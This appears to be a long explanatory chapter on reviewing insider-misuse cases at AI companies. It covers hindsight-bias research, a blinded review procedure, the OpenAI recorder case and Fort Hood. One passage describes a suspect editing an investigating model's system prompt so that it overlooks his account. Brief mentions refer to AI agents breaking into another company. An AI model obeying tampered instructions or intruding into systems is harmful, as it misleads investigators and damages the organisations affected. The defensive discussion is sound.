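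Whistleblower law limits which disclosures a company may punish. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other US protections mostly cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed broader federal protection for people who report AI risks.

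The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches in listed areas of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the AI Act itself. Staff can report internally or to an authority, and can go public under narrower conditions. An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

Neither SB 53 nor the directive treats a private safety group as an authority. An engineer might therefore be protected when she sends a document to a regulator but not when she sends it to an outside evaluator, unless her employer has authorised that. Investigators should check whether the flagged person has made a protected report before they recommend any penalty, and someone who isn't criticised in the report should decide whether to impose one.

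### AI systems as investigators' aids

An AI system can help with the slow parts of an investigation. It could combine Nora's logins, requests and badge records into a timeline, match her 60 questions against hundreds of test plans, and point out missing records. OpenAI has claimed that its models traced a hidden recording device. According to Constantin, the company also says that its new monitoring tools raised an alert more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach when it replayed the events leading up to it. However, that replay concerned the behaviour of AI agents. An innocent explanation for a person's behaviour may exist only in an unrecorded conversation.

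Easy searching also makes confirmation bias worse. An investigator might have time to check ten sources, but a model could search 50. If each source had a 20% chance of containing something suspicious, the model would almost certainly find something against any innocent person. Most of the language models in Flynt's simulation, for example, blamed an employee for an attacker's login. The investigator should ask a model to test each explanation on her list, including the innocent ones, and should open the underlying records herself.

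A suspect at an AI company may also be able to alter the model used to investigate him. An engineer who can edit an internal model's system prompt could add an instruction to overlook his account. The investigator should use a version that the suspect and his team can't change, and should log her own requests, since the model is a powerful tool for reading colleagues' private messages.

A person should make any decision that affects someone's job or access. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and it usually gives people a right to human review where such decisions are allowed. The AI Act classes systems that monitor workers' behaviour as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight when the rules for high-risk systems take effect. Human review adds little protection if the manager approves every recommendation within seconds.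 As a safeguard, the manager can write down their own assessment of the evidence before seeing the model's, so that the company can check how often the two differ.

The employee also needs a way to appeal. The company should tell her what it thinks she did, show her as much of the evidence as it can safely share, and let her reply to someone who took no part in the original decision. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI never asked them about one of the allegations circulating about them, which concerned a board-level memo, so they had no chance to answer it. OpenAI has said little about its procedure, and a confidential appeal could test such a claim without making the evidence public. If Nora won her appeal, the company would need to restore her access and correct its records, including any score the false alarm had added to her file.

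## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

In the earlier example, the checklist gave a 1.6% chance that Victor, a billing analyst, was misusing his company's AI assistant, so nobody read his questions. Suppose he then sells news of the merger and the company catches him. A manager who opens the log will find his questions about executives' meetings and wonder how anyone missed them. Part of her reaction is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. She may also show outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Most of the evidence on both biases comes from studies of students, doctors and mock jurors.

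### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the best-known experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One covered a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them, so the passage gave reasons to expect either side to win.

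Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these four groups was given a different ending, so three of the endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been. The table shows the averages for one set of students.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this had happened |
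|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. Reading that an outcome had happened raised the average estimate of its probability in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave to it. In the formula for combining signs on a checklist, this knowledge would therefore act like an extra sign with a likelihood ratio of about 2. If it affected Victor's manager in the same way, she would think his records had implied a 3% chance of misuse instead of 1.6%. The company's threshold for reading his questions was 2%, so she would wrongly blame the security team for not reading them.

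Some of the increase could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge has good reason to raise the estimate of their chances, perhaps from 50% to 60%. The students had information about only one war, and nobody can say what the right probability was.

A second experiment addressed this objection by asking 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. They largely failed, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. For the real outcome of a near-riot in Atlanta, students who had read no ending gave 11.3%, while those trying to ignore the ending gave 24.6%. The war passage, however, showed almost no difference for a British victory (29.4% and 29.8%). Fischhoff attributed the weaker results for that passage to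 chance.

The third experiment is closest to a reviewer's task, because a reviewer has to work out what somebody else could have known. Students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered. Students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than students who didn't.

### Memory, inevitability and foresight

Hindsight bias has three parts, as Roese and Vohs explain in *Hindsight Bias* (2012). People misremember what they used to think, come to see the event as inevitable, and believe they could have foreseen it.

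Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth observed the memory error in people who had estimated the likelihood of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events that hadn't. Victor's manager might similarly remember warning a colleague about him when she had only remarked that he asked a lot of questions.

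A 1931 New Jersey court ruling illustrates the sense of inevitability. The court penalised the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the stock market crash of 1929. According to the ruling, quoted in Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022), the general public had known that a crash was "almost sure to occur". If that had been true, few people would have been holding shares when the market crashed.

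The belief that one could have foreseen an event is more personal because it concerns one's own ability. The manager might feel sure she would have caught Victor had she been reading the logs. A dated note from before his arrest could correct her memory of what she said, but it wouldn't necessarily change her belief that his crime was bound to happen or that she would have stopped it. Roese and Vohs acknowledge that there is still little evidence for separating the three parts.

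The bias tends to be stronger when people have a good explanation for what happened. Even a surprising event can produce a strong bias, but only after people find a way to explain it. Misuse by a trusted colleague is surprising, but the critical-path model can supply an explanation. If the manager learns that Victor had debts and a poor review, his conduct will seem to follow from them.

Knowing the outcome can also change what witnesses remember. In a study by Carli that Roese and Vohs describe, people read an account of a date, which in some versions ended in a rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it. The same may have happened to some of the coworkers whom Whitty interviewed about insider attacks.

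Roese and Vohs argue that people can still properly use what they have learned to guide present and future decisions, but that it is wrong to use it to judge someone who didn't have it. In their example, a manager hires a well-recommended employee and has to dismiss him a year later. Senior managers look into the hiring, find several "warning signs" and mark her down for missing them. Victor's company could reasonably start watching for questions like his, while accepting that its security team had handled his log correctly.

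### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff's work drew on Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why Japan's December 1941 attack on the US fleet in Hawaii came as a surprise. In this kind of analysis, a signal is evidence that points to what is about to happen, and noise is the other information that arrives with it and points elsewhere or nowhere. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to a group of his papers, Fischhoff credits Wohlstetter with showing how people came to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

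On 27 November 1941, the Navy warned its commanders to expect Japanese landings in the Philippines, on the Thai or Kra peninsula, or in Borneo. Japan did attack the Philippines and Malaya, so the evidence behind the warning was reasonable, but it drew attention away from Hawaii. After the attack, anyone asking why the fleet had been caught unprepared had little reason to reread that evidence. They focused on the evidence about Hawaii, which now looked like a clear message. Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage that Fischhoff quotes, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear".

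Fischhoff's students sorted facts the same way when they rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the war passage was to the outcome. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won gave it an average of 5.78, compared with 4.11 from those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from those who read no ending. In the second experiment, students who were trying to ignore a British victory still thought they would have seen the fact's importance without knowing the result.

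Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes legal researchers who similarly explain that people looking back for the causes of an event concentrate on earlier facts that fit it and give the others little weight.

In the week when Victor asked about the merger, the company's analysts might also have seen an engineer downloading a large dataset just before resigning, a safety tester sending dangerous requests at midnight, and an account active in two cities at once. All three would have seemed more urgent than questions about calendars. If they turned out to be innocent, few people would remember them a year later, and the manager would read Victor's log with nothing more alarming beside it. This differs from the missing-baseline problem in testing a checklist, because even someone who knew how common each sign was could forget what else the analysts had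 to deal with that week.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias can appear even when everyone agrees on the odds. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment by Baron and Hershey in which people learned that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation, then rated a surgeon's decision to operate. Those who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision more favourably than those who read that it had failed. Both groups had the same figure for the risk, so hindsight about the probability can't easily explain the difference.

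Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgement. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases of patient harm. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. According to Peters, judgements that the care had been appropriate fell by 31% when the injury was permanent. All the doctors knew that the patients had been harmed, so a difference in severity was enough to change their view of the same treatment.

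Two analysts at an AI company might each clear an employee on identical evidence. If the first employee was only curious and the second sold a working cyberattack, managers would probably judge the second analyst more harshly. The difference in harm would justify a different threshold for clearing an employee only if the analysts could have foreseen it.

Anyone who makes many decisions about small risks will eventually be unlucky. Suppose an analyst properly closes 50 unrelated alerts, each with a 2% chance of being real misuse. The chance that at least one of them is real is:

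**1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%**

An analyst with this record is therefore more likely than not to have cleared a misuser, even if every decision was sound. A manager who looked only at the case that went wrong could mistake a normal result for carelessness.

### Experiments on missed precautions

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge a precaution that someone decided not to take. Their participants, 76 Stanford undergraduates, watched a 30-minute slide show with recorded testimony about a city's new drawbridge. Keeping an operator at the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood that the operator could prevent would cost $1 million. Hiring the operator was therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but it had never risen as high as the bridge.

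One group watched a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The others watched a trial with almost the same testimony, held after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. In the planning group, 6 of 25 people (24%) wanted to hire the operator. In the ordinary trial group, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring one. In a second trial group, which also received instructions meant to reduce hindsight bias, 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable.

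Combining the two trial groups gives a gap of 33 percentage points. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points. The format may also have contributed, because people are expected to assign blame in a trial but not in a planning hearing. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge this, and add that people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet occurred. If so, someone looking back might judge the risk more accurately than the planners did. Even then, it would be unfair to punish the planners for a judgement that most people in their position would have made.

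Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, studied a situation closer to that of an analyst who clears a flagged employee. They gave 297 local residents written cases about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. In one version the patient became violent, in another he didn't, and a third gave no outcome. The therapist had taken some precautions, such as alerting the police. People who read that the patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and they were more likely to find the therapist negligent. Because everyone did the same task, the difference between a hearing and a trial can't explain this result.

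Peters describes a real case, cited by Labine and Labine, in which a psychiatric patient shot and killed his mother as she tried to stop him firing a gun in his aunt's house. Her estate argued that his psychiatrist should have foreseen the danger to her. The only evidence of a threat was a note from an emergency-room visit two years earlier, which recorded that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". A Michigan appeals court concluded that she was a foreseeable victim. The note may have deserved attention when a doctor wrote it, but it looked like a warning of her death only after the shooting.

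### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Estimates of the effect's size vary with the task. In a 1988 study that Peters describes, doctors and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for a patient. Of those who didn't know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 50% of those who knew it but tried to answer as if they didn't. Peters also cites a review by Rachlinski, which estimated that hindsight raises the perceived probability of an event by 15%.

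A shift in probability matters most when it changes a verdict. Labine and Labine's findings fit a 1991 estimate by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, who combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. They estimated that when a task is unfamiliar, as many as 18% to 27% of observers may change their decision, for example from "not negligent" to "negligent", because they know that an event occurred. On a panel of ten inexperienced reviewers, that would be two or three people, enough to overturn a close vote.

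FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the estimates followed a bell curve, an average person who knew the outcome would have given a higher figure than about 73% of those who didn't. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the same team also reproduced a related 1977 experiment, using 608 people, and found a smaller effect (d = 0.40).

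*Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the failed replications, which repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. The analysis they had registered in advance showed no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. An exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons found an effect of only 0.12. Pinto (2024) also found no significant difference. The two failed replications may be related, since both added the same question about symptoms of depression.

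Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, in areas from medicine to accounting, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on this one experiment. But the failures suggest that the size of the bias depends on who takes part and what they read, and even Fischhoff's second experiment found almost no bias for a British victory. A company should expect the bias in its reviews but shouldn't assume that subtracting a fixed number of points will correct for it.

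Laboratory cases are also much simpler than a real review. Participants usually spend a few minutes alone with a short text and face no consequences if they are wrong. Peters points out that real juries have fuller evidence, have more at stake and discuss the case together. He thinks these differences combined could considerably weaken the bias, though probably not remove it. A company's reviewers may share some of those advantages, but unlike jurors, they may know the people involved or have their own decisions to defend. No published experiment appears to have tested how people review a missed case of AI misuse.

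### Which remedies work

Telling people about hindsight bias usually doesn't eliminate it. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which warnings, appeals to try harder and rewards for unbiased answers all failed. Their own instructions to mock jurors also failed, although the judge twice asked the jurors to consider how events could have turned out differently.

Making people produce the alternatives themselves has worked better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) had participants state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, and Davies (1987) had them list facts supporting different outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski report that such methods reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. They suspect their own jurors, who only had to imagine alternatives, may never have done so. For Victor, the written list would have to include innocent reasons why a billing analyst might ask about executives'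 meetings.

Even this remedy may not work for professionals. Conklin cites one study in which considering alternative outcomes did not reduce the bias in practising state judges, and another in which ranking the likelihood of alternatives did reduce it in mock jurors.

The wording of a warning may matter. Conklin describes a study of lawsuits against auditors in which a general explanation of hindsight bias had no effect, but a longer version worked. The longer version named facts the auditors couldn't have known, such as a deepening recession, and told jurors that using them would be unfair.

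Conklin argues that timing also matters and that most warnings come too late. He gave 132 online participants a short case about either a political rally that led to two killings or a practical joke that injured an elderly person. Half of them first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened. Those who read the warning put the chance that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% among those who did not.

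That is a large reduction, but some of it may not be a reduction in bias. Conklin had no group that was unaware of the injury, so nobody knows what an unbiased estimate would have been. The warning told people that they tended to guess too high, so some may simply have lowered their answers, possibly by too much. Timing can't be the whole explanation either, because Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave the first warning before any witness spoke, though after describing the flood, and it still had no effect.

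The format of the evidence can make hindsight bias worse. Conklin cites a 2006 study in which a computer-animated reconstruction of an accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text with a diagram. A smooth replay of an insider's logins and questions might have a similar effect, because it would show only the events that led to the misuse and leave out the other outcomes that seemed possible at the time.

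Hiding the outcome from the people who judge the decision is the most direct way to address this bias. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting negligence trials, so that jurors would decide whether the defendant acted reasonably before hearing about the injury. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but Conklin reports that studies of split trials have had mixed results. Jurors can probably guess that someone was hurt, since there would otherwise be no trial.

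## Reviewing a case after the fact

A company reviewing a case of misuse can give some of its reviewers a file that leaves out the outcome, whereas a court can hardly hide from jurors that someone was hurt. The company can also look for employees who showed the same warning signs but did nothing wrong. Both steps take longer than rereading the guilty person's log in a meeting, but they give a better idea of what anyone could have known at the time.

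### A review procedure

1. Write a timeline with two dates for every fact: when it happened, and when each person or team could first have known about it. If investigators read a May text message in October, the company learned of it in October.
2. List what else was competing for the same people's attention, using the alert queue and not their memories.
3. Count how many other employees showed each sign in the same period.
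4. Ask some reviewers to judge the file as it stood before the discovery, without telling them how the case ended.
5. Compare the case with others that began in the same way and ended harmlessly.
6. Only then decide whether anyone made a bad decision.

Reviewers judge decisions last because a manager who has already concluded that an analyst was careless will have little interest in how many other people asked similar questions. People whose decisions are under review should not assemble the file, since whoever chooses the documents can largely determine the result.

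### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, was charged in October 2026 over a recorder hidden in an executive conference room. Prosecutors also allege that he used AI tools to build the recorder and find out where executives met, which makes the case useful for trying out the procedure. The charge itself does not concern an AI model, and OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

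According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or take part in meetings there.

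The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the employee nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. OpenAI then installed a camera there, and on 5 October it allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found a similar recorder with his wallet and ID, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

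Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* dates the indictment to 27 October. He has pleaded not guilty, and the defence calls him a curious tinkerer. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

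Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October but ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

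Reports disagree about several dates. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) dates the arrest to 8 October, and Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* says Alfozan joined OpenAI in September 2025. The Justice Department dates the arrest to 9 October and his start at OpenAI to July 2025. Its dates are more reliable because they come from the agency that arrested him and from the complaint.

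A more misleading error appears in a KQED photo caption, which says that footage from 5 October showed Alfozan planting the recorder. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) repeats the claim. Staff had found the recorder five days earlier, so the footage can't show anyone planting it. A reviewer who trusted the caption would think OpenAI had filmed the crime.

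### What OpenAI could have seen

Much of the most striking evidence became public weeks after the arrest. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors wrote in a memorandum filed on 18 October that Alfozan had exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a Saudi AI initiative. He allegedly agreed but said he would wait until his OpenAI shares vested. Prosecutors also found internal searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune, says these concerned the Saudi communications ministry and the state AI company Humain.

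By the time of another filing on 23 November, prosecutors had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, and some of these had AI-generated transcripts. At the bail hearing the next day, a prosecutor said there were 540 recordings in total, a figure that includes everything on the device, not just bugged meetings.

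The table shows when each alleged sign became public and whether OpenAI could have seen it before staff found the recorder. Explanations marked "defence" come from Alfozan's lawyers, and the others are only possibilities.

| Alleged sign | Public from | Visible to OpenAI before 30 September? | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to an internal tool about meeting rooms and where executives met | 13 October | Yes, if it kept the questions and someone had a reason to read them | Finding his way around, or planning a meeting |
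| Questions to an internal tool about meetings with Saudi officials | 18 October | Yes, on the same conditions | Interest in his employer's dealings with his home country |
| Questions from his wife's chatbot account about building and hiding a recorder | 13 October | Not in the ordinary course of monitoring staff | A hobby. Defence: the electronics at home monitor heat, water use and a cat's litter box |
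| Private messages with a Saudi royal | 18 October | No, they were on his phone | A job offer. Defence: he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government |
| One-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October | 13 October | Probably only his request for leave | Defence: he was about to start parental leave, and his wife's permission to stay ended that day |
| Recordings and transcripts on his own computer | 23 November | Probably not, unless he moved them over the company's network | Notes of his own meetings, though prosecutors say he did not attend many of them |
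| Walking near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September | 13 October | Yes, on camera, but nobody had a reason to look | A desk or a regular meeting nearby |

Of the warning signs, the travel plans looked most different after the defence replied. One-way tickets bought shortly before a hidden recorder turns up look like an escape. But Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan's lawyers said he had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, and that immigration rules barred his wife from staying in the United States beyond 12 October. A manager who saw only the leave request in September would have known that a new father wanted time off.

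His wife's account contains the evidence that is hardest to explain innocently. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*, someone used the account between 24 and 30 September to ask about building, testing and hiding a recorder. Prompts from 27 and 28 September included the unique network address of the recorder found in the conference room, but nobody could have made that match until staff had the recorder.

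The recordings also complicate the timeline. Prosecutors say Alfozan had recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, but the recorder found on 30 September had been in place for only about two days. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. If prosecutors are right, most of the recordings must have come from another device or location. The October memorandum mentions photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

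### A sweep found the recorder

Staff reportedly found the recorder in a routine sweep, and no checklist is reported to have led OpenAI to Alfozan. Because a sweep looks for an object instead of a person, it would have worked equally well if the culprit had been a cleaner, a visitor or an executive. It also doesn't require anyone to read an employee's messages. But it can't find someone who misuses an AI model by typing questions, because there is no object to find.

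OpenAI said it then used its own models to identify the employee who had planted the device. "We used our models to understand the device and where it had come from", it said in a statement quoted in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*. However, OpenAI sells those models, and it did not answer the Los Angeles Times' request for more information. The reported evidence consists of camera footage, questions in logs and a matching network address. A person with access to the same records might have found all of it, although a model could have found it faster.

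Investigators have not publicly said which chatbot his wife's account was with. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI may have been able to search its customers' conversations for the recorder's network address. Few employers can run such a search, so a reviewer should ask whether OpenAI did, who approved it and whose conversations it covered.

### Competing alerts and other people's questions

In September, OpenAI's security staff were also looking for the source of the leak to The Information, and OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers on 1 October, a day after staff found the recorder. The company was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach. An engineer's questions about meeting rooms would have seemed trivial compared with a suspected leak of model designs or AI agents breaking into another company. Reviewers could check the alert queue to see whether anyone saw those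 questions.

The next step is to count how many other employees asked similar questions. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 1 in 50 asks an internal tool about executives' meeting rooms in a given month. That warning sign alone would flag 100 people. If one of them were planning to bug a room, the other 99 would be innocent. Reading each person's questions and checking them against their work might take two hours per person, or five weeks of one analyst's time for all 100.

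Adding a second sign, such as walking past the executive conference room, might not shorten the list much, because people who work near a room are also more likely to ask about it.

A reviewer also has to define the sign as someone might have written it in August. If the sign is asking about executive rooms, asking about Saudi officials, walking past one particular door and having leave booked for October, it may well fit only one employee. But anybody on the list of 100 would be unique if described in that much detail, including the assistant who was booking a birthday lunch. The researchers who tested Oxford's detection software had the same problem when they found a striking pattern after learning who the insider was.

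### Judging the file without the ending

For the blind part of the review, OpenAI could limit Alfozan's file to what the company held on 29 September. That would leave out the WhatsApp messages, his wife's chatbot questions and the recordings on his computer. Staff could then mix his file with those of nine colleagues who had asked similar questions and ask reviewers which of the ten they would have investigated.

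Suppose ten reviewers learn how the case ended and ten do not. Eight of the informed reviewers say they would have investigated Alfozan, compared with three of the uninformed. The uninformed group's rate is a better guide to what a competent analyst would have done in September. Part of the gap could be chance, because the groups are small, but the rest would be an estimate of how much knowing the outcome influenced the informed reviewers. If the uninformed reviewers chose innocent colleagues' files just as often as Alfozan's, the company's records contained nothing that set him apart.

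The publicity makes blinding difficult. Most people in the industry would recognise a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who asked about conference rooms, so the file would need a different country, building and job. Reviewers from another industry might be less likely to recognise the case. At the end, the organisers should ask all reviewers whether they recognised it, and separately analyse the answers of those who did.

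In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, said that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything". Changing the country in the case would also test whether reviewers treat it as evidence. Half of them could read about a Saudi engineer asking about meetings with Saudi officials, and the other half about a Canadian engineer asking the same about Canadian officials. If many more of them wanted to investigate the Saudi engineer, his nationality would have influenced them more than his conduct. Some might defend that by saying the two countries pose different espionage risks, but they would at least have to argue for it openly.

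Including harmless cases also shows how many innocent people a stricter rule would have affected. A manager who looks only at Alfozan might conclude that analysts should investigate everyone who asks about executive rooms. The colleagues' files would show her who else they would have investigated, such as a recruiter arranging interviews or a new employee who was lost. She might still choose the rule, but she would know that in a year the company might have caught one person and read the private questions of a thousand others.

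### Remembered and recorded warnings

One press report on the case said that former OpenAI employees "were not surprised". That could mean they had distrusted Alfozan, thought the offices were easy to bug, or expected spies at any leading AI company. Only the first would involve a missed warning sign about him. The remark came after the arrest, when people tend to remember their earlier suspicions as stronger than they were. A reviewer should ask each former employee what they had noticed, when, whom they told and whether they wrote it down.

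Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later dismissed, has said that he wrote an internal memo in 2023 warning that the company's defences against theft by foreign actors were badly inadequate, and that he shared it with board members. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read staff discussions on an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023. OpenAI disputed Aschenbrenner's description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach before he joined.

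William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Both men gave their warnings before Alfozan joined the company, so the warnings were not about him and news of his arrest could not have influenced them. Both mainly concerned the theft of models or research secrets, and a company could fix every weakness in its access controls and still leave a conference room television unguarded. The warnings show that people had told OpenAI its defences against insiders were weak, but they do not show that it then did nothing. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, the month Alfozan was hired, that the company had tightened its security and that some rooms now required fingerprint checks. A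 reviewer would want to know whether the executive conference room had such a lock and, if so, how Alfozan got past it.

A dated warning is better evidence than a memory because nobody can reword it after the event. But hindsight can still affect which warnings people look for. If a company receives 200 written security complaints in a year, one of them will probably resemble whatever goes wrong next. The reviewer should read all 200 and ask whether the relevant one was more specific or urgent than the rest when it arrived.

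Sometimes a danger was obvious beforehand, and then hindsight bias is no excuse for having ignored it. Suppose an office manager writes to her director on 1 August that anyone can walk into the executive conference room, and that a $2,000 lock would fix the problem. The director reads the message and has the money, but does nothing and gives no reason. That is a poor decision whether or not anyone ever bugs the room. If someone does bug it in September, the director might say that the danger is obvious only in retrospect, but the message shows that the office manager saw it in August and told him.

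The same reasoning applies to the warnings that House Democrats say two OpenAI employees gave executives before the Hugging Face breach. If the employees put those warnings in writing, a reviewer can check what they asked for and how the executives replied.

### Fort Hood

The US government had far more recorded evidence before the shooting at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, where Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people on 5 November 2009. The FBI's director asked William Webster, a former director, to lead an independent review of how the bureau had handled what it knew. The Webster Commission published its final report in 2012.

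FBI staff in San Diego were already reading the messages of Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical preacher, when Hasan first wrote to him in December 2008. In January, they asked colleagues in Washington to look into Hasan. The officer who took on the request did not examine it until late May, when he spent about four hours on it. He relied largely on Army records that praised Hasan and decided not to interview him. The San Diego staff thought this inquiry was thin but eventually dropped the matter. Hasan meanwhile kept writing, and the staff reading his later messages did not connect them with the first ones, partly because their database did not link the messages automatically.

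The commission examined these steps in order and asked what each person had seen at the time. It also considered how many intercepted messages the San Diego staff had to read. It found several mistakes but thought it unfair to hold those staff responsible for the deaths. Its 18 recommendations covered areas such as policy, training and computer systems. Separating blame from recommendations in this way is worth copying, because an organisation can need a better database even if nobody deserves to lose their job.

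The Army's records show why dates matter. *A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011), a report by the leaders of the Senate's homeland security committee, took its title from what an instructor and a colleague had each called Hasan, but his formal evaluations presented his interest in violent extremism as valuable research. A reviewer with only the colleagues' recollections might suspect hindsight. But slides also survived from a talk Hasan gave in 2007, and they show that his audience had reason for concern two years before the shooting. The evaluations are equally useful because they show what the officer in Washington would have read when he checked the file.

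The two cases call for different remedies. At Fort Hood, different parts of the government already held the messages, the slides and the evaluations, but nobody put them together. In Alfozan's case, most of the serious evidence was on his own devices or in his wife's account, where an employer generally has no right to look. If OpenAI had shared information better internally, it might have connected his questions with the camera footage, but it wouldn't have found the messages or the recordings.

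### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan use Hasan's case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), which they wrote mainly to help protect nuclear facilities. The guide presents ten lessons from past failures, each worded as a mistake to avoid. Hasan's case supports the lesson that organisations shouldn't assume anyone will interpret red flags correctly. Even when colleagues report a concern, managers may prefer to pass a difficult employee to another unit, a problem that a longer checklist would not solve.

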